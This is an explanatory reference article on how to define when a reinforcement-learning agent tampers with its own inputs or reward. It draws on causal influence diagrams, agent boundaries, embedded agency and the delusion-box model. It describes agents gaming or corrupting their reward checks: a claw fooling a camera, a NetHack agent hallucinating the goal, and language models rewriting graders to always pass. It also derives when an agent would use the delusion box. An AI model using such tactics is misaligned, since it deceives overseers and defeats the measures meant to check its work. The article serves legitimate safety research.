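# Defining When an Agent Tampers with Its Own Inputs

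## Agents, observations and rewards, and seven cases to sort

Input tampering occurs when an artificial agent improperly alters the signals that reach it, either its sensor readings or the information a program uses to compute its reward. AI safety researchers worry about it because a learning agent acts on the same world that it measures. A robot rewarded whenever its camera shows a clean floor can earn the reward by mopping the floor or by putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. Most people would call using the photograph tampering, but it is hard to define why, because any robot with a moving camera also changes its own images. No formal definition yet separates the photograph from ordinary movement without an added assumption about what the camera is for or how it ought to behave.

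*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real case in which engineers trained a robot claw to grasp objects. People watched the claw through a single camera and judged whether it was holding the object. After training, the claw hovered between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it, and the team had to add visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Whether the claw tampered with a view or merely exploited a weak test depends on how those terms are defined, and the definitions require a few formal concepts.

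### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical score. At each time step the agent (whatever learns and decides) receives information about its environment, an *observation*, and chooses an action. One step later a number arrives, the *reward*, together with a new observation, and the cycle begins again. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process: a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, a set of rewards, and a function

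$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to a condition on the states, each of which must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A rule for choosing actions is a *policy*, and training searches for one that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible.

A *reward function* is a procedure, usually a program, that turns information about the world into a number, the reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto place this computation outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. That is true by stipulation in a mathematical model, but it may not be true in a machine. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016),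 Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even an abstract score has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of action could interfere with it.

The basic model also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but no robot does. In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the agent gets only an observation $O_t$ that depends on the state $S_t$, and a good policy may need the entire history of observations and actions. The reward function often has no more information about the state than the agent does. If it uses only a camera image, it gives the same reward for any two states that produce the same image. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn that reward by closing its eyes. They added that there is always some reward function of actions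 and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated for practical use.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish two rewards. The *observed reward* is what the agent receives, $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function running at time $t$. The *intended reward* is $R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ stands for the settings the designers meant. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, but each of these values is set by a tile on the grid, and stepping on the tile flips the value's sign. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and collects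 everything. Each rock it delivers then adds one to the observed reward and subtracts one from the intended reward.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to find out whether an agent would benefit from altering something. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for the rewards or other *utilities* that the agent maximises. Solid arrows into circles or diamonds show possible causal influences, and dotted arrows into squares show what the agent knows when it decides.

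Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a content recommender as an example. Its decision is which posts to show, its utility is the user's clicks, and between them sits the user's opinion. Three arrows connect the nodes: posts to clicks, posts to opinion, and opinion to clicks. The designers want the clicks but do not want the system to work on the user's opinion to get them. The paper defines an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ for such worries. Keep the agent's best decision in force everywhere except in its effect on $X$, give $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, and call the resulting utility $U_{X_d}$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

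$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

In other words, the agent's control over $X$ affects its score. By a theorem in the same paper, a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that a path in it makes the incentive possible. Whether the incentive is present depends on the numbers, as two invented examples with the same diagram show. In both, political posts always turn the user partisan and apolitical posts never do. In the first, partisan users click on half of the posts they see and moderate users on a fifth, whatever the posts are about. The best policy is to show political posts, and the whole gain comes from changing the user's opinion, because a moderate user shown the same posts would click on only a fifth of them. In the second, all users click on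 half of the political posts and a fifth of the others, whatever their opinions. The best policy is again to show political posts, and users again turn partisan, but the change of opinion earns the recommender nothing.

A missing path is much better evidence, because no choice of numbers can create influence where the diagram has no arrows. If the designers reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, no path leads from opinion to utility. The incentive to influence opinion then disappears, provided the predictions really are about the user as they were before. This is why Everitt and colleagues, in the reward-tampering paper, use diagrams only to assert the absence of a motive to tamper. They list other limits of the method in *Agent Incentives*: someone must already know the causal structure, the graph does not measure how strong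 an incentive is, and it is poorly suited to causal relations that change over time.

### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

Observed and intended reward can differ in several ways, and the names for them overlap. *Reward gaming* exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with the reward process. In the stock example, an agent steering a boat in the video game CoastRunners was trained on the game's score. It circled in a lagoon and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, according to Dharna and colleagues. Every point was genuine by the rules of the game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one. It calls a proxy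 unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. This definition compares two totals, regardless of how the gap between them arose, so it can't be used by itself to distinguish the boat from a robot with a photograph over its lens.

An agent is *tampering* when it interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) names four parts of that process that an agent might be able to reach: the feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observation the function takes as input, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the resulting number. Interfering with the observation is *input tampering*, which roughly means changing how the observation depends on the world beyond what the designers allowed for. Interfering with the feedback, the code or the register is *reward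 function tampering*, as when the agent flips the tiles on the grid.

The line between input tampering and gaming is less firm. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a false input causes an intact reward function to give the wrong reward. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent in the dungeon game NetHack the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent stayed near the entrance, killed and ate a yellow mold, and began to hallucinate, a state in which the game displays monsters as other characters. It then had to survive next to a monster until the monster appeared as the Oracle and the automatic check recorded success. The agent's 40 percent success rate impressed the researchers until they watched the recordings. The case is hard to sort because the agent corrupted the check's input using only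 legal moves. Dharna and colleagues, who sort such cases by whether the reward or the environment was at fault, concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

*Wireheading* is the oldest and loosest term. It comes from Larry Niven's 1969 fiction about people with electrodes in their pleasure centres, and the idea behind the fiction goes back to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. The review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes how their rats worked energetically and persistently for electrical stimulation of the brain. Amodei and colleagues apply the word to an agent that physically interferes with the implementation of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it to mean manipulating the measurement process, particularly the observation channel, which makes it nearly a synonym for input tampering.

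Leo Gao's short post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes four behaviours. In specification gaming, the agent arranges the world so that the reward function returns a high value for something its creators did not mean to encourage. In input tampering, the agent gives the reward function the inputs it would receive in a desirable world; Gao's examples are interference with sensors and virtual reality. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function itself. In wireheading, which Gao defines narrowly, the agent bypasses the function and sets the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, as a drug that acts on dopamine receptors does. Specification gaming can happen in any environment, and input tampering needs only partial observation, but reward function tampering and wireheading need an agent that is physically part of its environment. One reader replied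 that everything except specification gaming could be grouped together, because an agent that judged plans by its present model of the world would reject all three. That may be right about the remedy, but an observer still has to recognise the behaviour, and overwriting a reward register leaves different traces from covering a lens.

Current writing on language models mostly uses the term *reward hacking*, which also has two meanings. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from cheating on a task that a user sets in plain language. A model may cheat on such a task even if no faulty reward taught it to. "Reward tampering" has a narrower use in this writing. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of 92,761 examples from eleven datasets, it means reward function tampering, where a model directly modifies whatever computes its reward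 or checks its work, for instance by replacing a grading function with one that always returns a pass. *Misgeneralisation* is separate from both tampering and gaming. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain that it occurs when a system extrapolates possibly correct feedback in ways nobody intended.

### Seven things a cleaning robot might do

The following cases are this reference's own illustration, built on the robot that closes its eyes. A cleaning robot has a camera on a movable mount. The camera writes each image to a file, a program reads the file, and the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step at which the image shows a clean floor. The robot does one of these things:

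1. It scrubs the floor.
2. It turns the camera to a clean corner.
3. It wipes the lens.
4. It switches on a lamp.
5. It hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera.
6. It tapes the photograph to the lens.
7. It overwrites the image file with a picture of a clean floor.

In all seven cases, the agent changed its input, because the robot's action left the file with different contents than it would otherwise have had. A causal influence diagram at this level of detail does little to distinguish the cases, because each one runs from action to image to reward. Cutting every path from action to image would remove the robot's motive for taping up the photograph, but also its motive for scrubbing. Splitting the middle of the diagram into "floor" and "camera" separates the scrubbing, but wiping the lens and taping a photograph over it still share a path.

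Other quick tests also sort some cases wrongly. If tampering is any act that raises the reward without making the floor cleaner, both photographs and the overwritten file count, but so does wiping the lens when the floor was already clean and a smudge looked like dirt. If tampering is any alteration of the camera, wiping the lens counts and hanging a photograph in the room does not. Surprise is also a poor test, because a designer who had never thought of the lamp might be delighted by it. DeepMind (2020) placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from a robot that flips a Lego block it should have stacked to Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, and said it had no objective way to distinguish them.

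A definition that sorts the cases also needs a *boundary* around the agent and a *true signal* to compare with the one that arrived. Overwriting the image file changes an input only if the file lies outside the boundary; if the agent is the whole robot, the file is part of its memory. The obvious candidate for the true signal in the taped photograph case is the view without the photograph, but the turned camera has no obvious candidate, because its picture of the corner is accurate.

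A definition also needs a *standard of proper response*, an account of how the image should vary as the floor varies, because comparing single images is not enough. When the floor happens to be clean, the photograph may match the true view exactly, but it is still unacceptable because it would not show a spill. Wiping the lens also changes how the image responds, for the better, but calling the change better assumes a *purpose*. A camera pointed at one corner does its job badly if it is meant to survey the room, but well if the owner wanted that corner inspected. The lamp helps a camera that looks for dirt and defeats the purpose of one meant to check whether the lights are off.

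The remaining issue is *attribution*. A photograph can fall across the lens because the robot taped it there, because the robot bumped a shelf, or because somebody opened a window. All three cause corruption, a mismatch between the signal that should have arrived and the one that did, but only the first is plainly tampering. The arrows in the diagram don't distinguish the tape from the bumped shelf. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intending an outcome and having an instrumental control incentive over it share the same graphical criteria, even though they are different things. The diagram has a path from the robot's action through the lens to the reward whether the robot taped the photograph up to get the reward or knocked it down by accident.

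## Where the agent ends and its input begins

Sutton and Barto give the usual rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*: anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This puts the boundary well inside the machine. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, because deciding to move an arm does not guarantee where the arm goes. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, so a camera is external even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

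Reward is the exception. Sutton and Barto choose to place its computation outside the agent, even though a robot presumably computes its reward inside its own body, perhaps in the same memory that holds its plans. If the robot learns to rewrite the program that computes its reward, the rule about control puts that program inside the agent, but Sutton and Barto's choice keeps it outside. Some definitions of input tampering instead assume that the reward function is private to the agent, which protects it equally well in theory.

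The image file raises a similar conflict. A robot with unrestricted write access can put anything in the file, so on a literal reading of Sutton and Barto's rule, the file is part of the agent. Overwriting it, like changing a plan, would then not be an act on the environment. They wrote the rule for people who are setting up a learning problem and already know what the agent can reach, so it helps little when the agent's reach is in dispute.

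They acknowledge that this leaves some freedom in where to draw the line. One robot may contain several agents, and a high-level agent's decisions may form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. In one of the chapter's exercises, they ask whether to draw the line for driving at the pedals and steering wheel, the tyres, the driver's muscles, or the choice of destination. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these places or whether the choice is free.

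### One robot, three boundaries

Light from the floor passes through the cleaning robot's lens to a sensor chip. The chip writes its reading to an image buffer (the file in the earlier cases), which a program then reads. The robot can hang a photograph in front of the camera, tape it to the lens, or overwrite the buffer. Whether each act counts as tampering with its input depends on where we draw the boundary between the robot and that input.

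If the boundary between the agent and its input runs along the front of the lens, the input is the light that falls on the glass. Both photographs are then objects the robot has moved in the room, and they change the light just as a moved chair would. Overwriting the file changes the agent's memory but not its input.

If the boundary is the surface of the chip, the lens becomes outside equipment that delivers the input. Taping something to the lens then interferes with that delivery, although the robot has done nothing different. If the boundary is at the buffer, the agent is only the program that reads it. Overwriting the file is then the clearest case of altering the input, because it changes what the agent reads.

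| Boundary | Input | Photograph hung in front | Photograph taped on | File overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the lens | Light on the glass | Acts on the world | Acts on the world | Changes the agent |
| Sensor chip | Light on the chip | Acts on the world | Alters the input | Changes the agent |
| Image buffer | Contents of the file | Acts on the world | Alters the input | Alters the input |

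The hanging photograph's label never changes, which is a problem because the photograph can put the same picture in the file as the taped one. Hanging it would count as altering the input only if the delivery equipment included the clear air between the floor and the lens, and the agent boundary does not determine whether it does. A Markov decision process has only an agent and an environment. To describe an action as "altering the input", we also need a channel that is outside the agent but distinct from the world it carries information about. A definition of input tampering therefore needs a second boundary, between the channel and the rest of the world.

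An observer often can't find the boundary between an agent and its environment by watching the agent learn. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examined a common step in training agents on Atari games, where software shrinks each screen image before a neural network receives it. The shrinking can count as part of the game or part of the player. The choice changes the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward achievable from each state and action, but many training algorithms run identically either way.

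Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and always predicts 0.5. The learner and its data are the same whether this limitation is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment, but the guarantee on its performance changes. If the limitation is part of the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative. If it is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, so the prediction is exactly right and the theorem guarantees at least 0.5.

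### Agents inside their environment

So far there has always been a boundary, even if its position was a choice. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question whether a real agent has one. They describe Alexei, who plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he never has to think about his own brain. Their other agent, Emmy, is inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same sort of parts, she can reason about and alter herself, and she has no well-defined input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*.

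The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reinforcement-learning agent with unlimited computing power. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the agent's actions, would print a particular series of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ on a universal computer $U$. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its weight halves with each extra bit of its length $\ell(q)$. The rest of the formula adds up the rewards up to a final step $m$ and picks the action with the highest average total, assuming the agent also makes the best choices later.

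Actions go into $q$, and observations and rewards come out. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models this arrangement as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that works on tapes, with a one-way tape for incoming actions and another for outgoing observations and rewards. AIXI can consider sticking a photograph over a lens, because the lens is part of what $q$ describes, but it cannot consider damage to the tapes or to its own reasoning, because no program $q$ contains them.

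Emmy has no such tapes, and her world may also contain copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two copies run the same code and have had the same experiences, she might think she controls one body or both, depending on where she draws the line around herself. It is then just as unclear which sensors are hers.

Embedded agents also have trouble comparing what they did with what they could have done. To tell whether an act altered an input, we have to ask what input would have arrived if the agent had acted otherwise. An agent that can predict its own choice gives the alternative a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability yields $0/0$. This is a serious problem for an agent reasoning about itself. It matters less to an outside engineer who can run the robot twice, so it does not rule out a definition of tampering that designers can use.

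Recent work on AIXI places the agent inside its world in one respect but leaves its input and output channels unchanged. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI does not consider any environment that contains a second AIXI, a gap the paper tries to close. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that.

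The most direct fix is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They proved that, in a very simple environment where the reward always equals the action, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule for some adversarially chosen sequence of actions. After they rescaled its beliefs into a proper probability distribution, it learned to predict every deterministic environment in the class, even with adversarial actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause this failure itself.

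In joint AIXI, the history is already sorted, with actions in the odd positions and observations and rewards in the even ones. Two related designs that Wyeth and Hutter review also keep this sorting: Reflective AIXI, which can reason about agents as powerful as itself, and Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. The exception is a 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence. This version also has nothing that can be called an input, so it cannot support a definition of input tampering unless someone adds an input channel by hand.

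### Partial embedding and six ways to tamper

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, treated the agent as only partly embedded in its environment. They started from AIXI, drew its parts as nodes in a causal graph, and let the agent's actions affect those parts one at a time. The agent could tamper with its reward, its observation, or its belief about the state of the world. It could change either the current value of each or the procedure that produces that value, which gives six ways to tamper. In the robot example, overwriting the file changes an observation, and taping a photograph to the lens changes the function that maps the room to the observation.

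Whether the agent gains from tampering depends on the graph. If the reward comes directly from the true state, the agent gains nothing by altering observations and can gain only by altering the reward or the reward function. If the reward depends on observations, as it does for a robot with a camera, the agent can also gain by altering the observation or the observation function. If the agent is rewarded for what it believes about the world, it can't gain by simply closing its eyes, because blocking its view of a mess gives it no evidence that the mess is gone. But a capable enough agent could edit the beliefs stored in its memory.

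The definitions build on the graph. An agent is dualistic if its action has a causal arrow to the state of the environment and to nothing else, and *partially embedded* otherwise. In an environment $q$, let $\Pi_D(q)$ be the set of policies for the dualistic agent and $\Pi_P(q)$ the set for the partially embedded one. A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if

$$\Pi_D(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)$$

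for every environment that is not "simple", meaning every environment in which neither set contains all possible policies. It is *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never share a policy. The idea is that access to its own parts leads the agent to behave differently. Majha and colleagues use "wireheading" for all six kinds of tampering, which is much broader than Gao's use of the word.

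This definition needs no true signal for comparison and no theory of what a camera is for, but it counts improvements as wireheading. Majha and colleagues concede that it may include desirable cases, such as an agent that changes its observation function and so collects better data. Wiping a smudge off the lens is one such case. Turning the camera may be another, depending on whether the modeller treats the camera's angle as part of the observation function or the state. They call the border between state and observation a difficult modelling choice, and loosely take observations to be the part of the world that directly affects the sensors. This border is the second line needed in the hanging photograph example, and here too the modeller chooses where to draw it.

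Majha and colleagues ran their simulations in AIXIjs, a program that implements an approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds. The agent looks for a tile that dispenses reward, and it loses points for moving and for bumping into walls. An existing demonstration included a blue tile that replaces the reward signal with the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$, once the agent visits it. Majha and colleagues added tiles that rewrite the reward function, the observations, or the observation function. The tile that rewrites observations makes the agent see reward dispensers wherever it goes. It acts as a kind of delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and the world.

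On grids from 7 to 20 squares wide, agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes missed it. So the motive that the graphs predict does appear in a working planner. But the experiments don't test the definition, because the researchers decided in advance that stepping on the blue tile was tampering.

### Tests that look for the boundary

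People keep drawing the boundary by hand, but *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment that could find it. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be ideal for blocking the water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe got wider.

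Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. To generalise the test, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a *mechanism*, a setting that determines how the variable depends on its causes. To find out whether one mechanism responds to another, the experimenters vary the second, hold all the rest fixed, and record whether the first changes.

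Further interventions distinguish the mouse's goals from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is, which identifies the choice as a decision made to get the cheese.

The procedure takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on them and their mechanisms, and produces a causal influence diagram with the decisions and utilities labelled. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can make a variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

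The diagram also shows what each decision responds to, but it can identify the input channel only among the variables on the list. Suppose the list for the cleaning robot includes the light at the lens, the chip's reading and the image file. With the file held fixed, nothing earlier in the chain affects the robot's choice, so the procedure draws an arrow to the decision from the file alone. If the modeller leaves the file off the list, the arrow comes from the chip's reading. Kenton and colleagues say that which variables count as decisions and utilities also depends on the list. If a utility is left out, the procedure will label its direct causes as utilities. If the model omitted the robot's reward, for example, the procedure would treat the image file as the goal.

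What counts as the agent can also be surprising. By this test, a thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but it is part of an agent that includes its designers, who would have built it differently for such a heater. Likewise, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

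Where the modeller draws the agent's boundary affects safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues consider a system with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which advises the actor by predicting the reward of each action. If the modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive over the state of the world or the reward, because the critic's aim is to predict accurately. If the modeller treats the whole system as one agent, the diagram does show this incentive. An analyst who draws the wrong boundary could therefore judge a system safe even though it tries to influence its reward.

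Kenton and colleagues also qualify the earlier claim that a missing path in a diagram is good evidence against a motive. In the recommender example, the system earned reward for clicks that a separate model predicted, so no path led through the user's opinion. But if engineers had fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictions and, in turn, the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram would not show this influence. They conclude that such diagrams are trustworthy only if no mechanism apart from the decision rules responds to another mechanism.

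### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for the boundary in statistics. Take a set of "internal" variables $z$ and call everything else, apart from a third set $b$, external variables $s$. The set $b$ is a *Markov blanket* for $z$ if

$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b),$$

which means that anyone who knows $b$ learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. In a graph of causes, the blanket of a node consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use blankets in the free energy principle, a mathematical framework meant to describe how organisms and other self-organising systems persist. They divide the blanket into sensory states and active states, and the sensory states look like a ready-made definition of an input channel.

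Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the calculation starts from a choice of what is inside. In his simulated "primordial soup" of particles, Friston stipulated that the eight most densely connected nodes were internal, and only then identified the blanket around them. The robot's boundary also depends on this choice. If only the program is internal, the file separates it from the room. If the program and the file are both internal, the chip separates them from the room, and if the chip is internal too, the lens does. All three boundaries in the table therefore pass the test.

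A blanket can also include things that nobody would call part of the agent. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of the knee-jerk reflex, in which a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same spinal neurons. If the brain's command is internal, the hammer is part of the patient's blanket because it is another cause of their activity. If the spinal neurons are internal instead, somebody else's kick takes the hammer's place in the blanket. The search for the nearest cause also has no natural end, since behind the retina there is a synapse, and behind the synapse an ion gate.

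Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that Markov blankets are features of a model, and that treating them as physical boundaries requires further assumptions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings, and think the critics underrate what blankets can explain. Their view may justify using blankets in explanations, but it does not determine whether the agent's boundary is at the lens or the chip.

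A better reply would be an algorithm that finds the inside without being told where it is, and Beck and Ramstead (2025) built one in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. It takes partial observations of many small components over time and labels each component as internal, boundary or external. The labels can change as an object moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings, and the algorithm favours the division that makes the overall dynamics simplest. It correctly labelled the parts of Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system.

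This removes the need to choose the agent's inside by hand, but the simplest boundary may be the wrong one for detecting tampering. The simplest way to divide a room containing a robot could well be at the robot's outer shell. The image file would then be part of the agent, so overwriting it could not count as altering an input. Beck and Ramstead themselves note that a blanket indicates only a possible division of a system into two interacting parts.

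### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test could find a unique boundary, because agency exists only relative to a *reference frame*. A frame consists of four commitments: a boundary, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for deciding whether it has a meaningful goal, and a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Someone must make these commitments before judging whether the system is an agent. The boundary separates what is internal from what is external, so choosing it also determines the input channel.

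Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. They also point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, and that a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such goals requires an extra principle, and they hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

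Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. It is also not fully independent of the other evidence, because its claim about boundaries relies partly on Jiang and its claim about the source of action relies partly on Kenton and colleagues. Still, the part that matters for tampering is well supported, namely that the lens, the chip and the buffer are all workable boundaries and that choosing between them takes some help from the modeller, even with causal experiments or Markov blankets.

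Calling the boundary arbitrary claims more than that evidence supports. Several boundaries may be possible, but one can still be better for a given job. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one way to choose, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For someone worried about tampering, a boundary at the buffer is more useful than one at the lens, because the overwritten file then doesn't count as part of the agent's private memory. But it also places the whole camera in the environment, so wiping the lens and taping a photograph over it both count only as ways of changing what the program will read next.

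## Tampering as a filter between the world and the agent

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) assumes the missing second boundary, between the world and the channel. It splits everything outside the agent into an *inner environment*, the world proper, and a *delusion box*, a filter between that world and the agent.

At each step the agent sends out an action with two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The second part acts on the inner environment, which responds with an output $o^e_t$. The first part is a program for the box, which runs it on that output, so that the agent receives

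$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box starts with the identity function, which lets everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in it reacts to the agent's choice of filter. Ring and Orseau count the reward as part of the observation, so a program can leave the camera picture alone and rewrite only the reward. For the cleaning robot, taping a photograph to the lens corresponds to a program that ignores its input and always returns a picture of a clean floor.

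This set-up suggests a simple definition of input tampering, as setting $d_t$ to anything but the identity. Ring and Orseau wanted to know which kinds of agent would use such a box if they had one, and they do not propose this definition.

### Four agents and the box

Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that treats programs as hypotheses about its environment, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that its observations contradict. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged across all computable environments, weighted in this way, though another agent may do better in a particular one. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is still useful in a thought experiment about delusion, because if an agent this capable uses the box, the reason is what it maximises rather than poor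 planning.

Ring and Orseau keep AIXI's way of planning but allow any prior $\rho$ over environments, and they replace the reward with a utility function $u(h)$ that scores a history $h$ of actions and observations. A horizon function $w$ says how much each future step counts. The agent picks the action with the highest value, where

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),\qquad v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha).$$

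The first equation averages over what the agent might observe next. The second adds the utility at this step to the value of the best action that follows. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since extended AIXI to any continuous utility function, again for an agent that interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts.

The *reward-seeking* agent has the reward as its utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let $P$ be its probability that a box exists, and $r$ the average reward per step it would expect without using the box in a world that has one. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 with probability $P$ and at worst 0 otherwise. If it does not, it gets $r$ in worlds with a box and at best 1 in worlds without. So

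$$v_{\text{yes}}> P,\qquad v_{\text{no}}< Pr+(1-P)=1-P(1-r).$$

Using the box is certain to be better once $P>1-P(1-r)$, and collecting the terms in $P$ gives

$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that earns no reward honestly ($r=0$) uses the box once it thinks a box is more likely than not, so its threshold is 1/2. The threshold rises to 2/3 at $r=0.5$ and to 10/11 (about 0.91) at $r=0.9$. The more reward an agent earns honestly, the surer it must be before it uses the box, but the threshold stays below 1 unless its honest reward is perfect.

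These bounds assume the worst case for using the box, so the formula gives the latest point at which the agent starts using it. Suppose instead that the agent still earns its usual reward when it tries to program a box that does not exist. The expected gain from trying is then $P(1-r)$, which is positive however small $P$ is. An agent with $r=0.9$ that assigns only a 10% probability to the box existing would gain 0.01 per step.

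The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for $P$ to be as high as the argument needs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1. This assumption is the weakest step, because AIXI stops exploring once it expects nothing useful from it, so a learner that settles early into a good routine might never discover the box. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard adds that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. Within its limits, the comparison of values is sound, and it doesn't depend on AIXI's particular prior.

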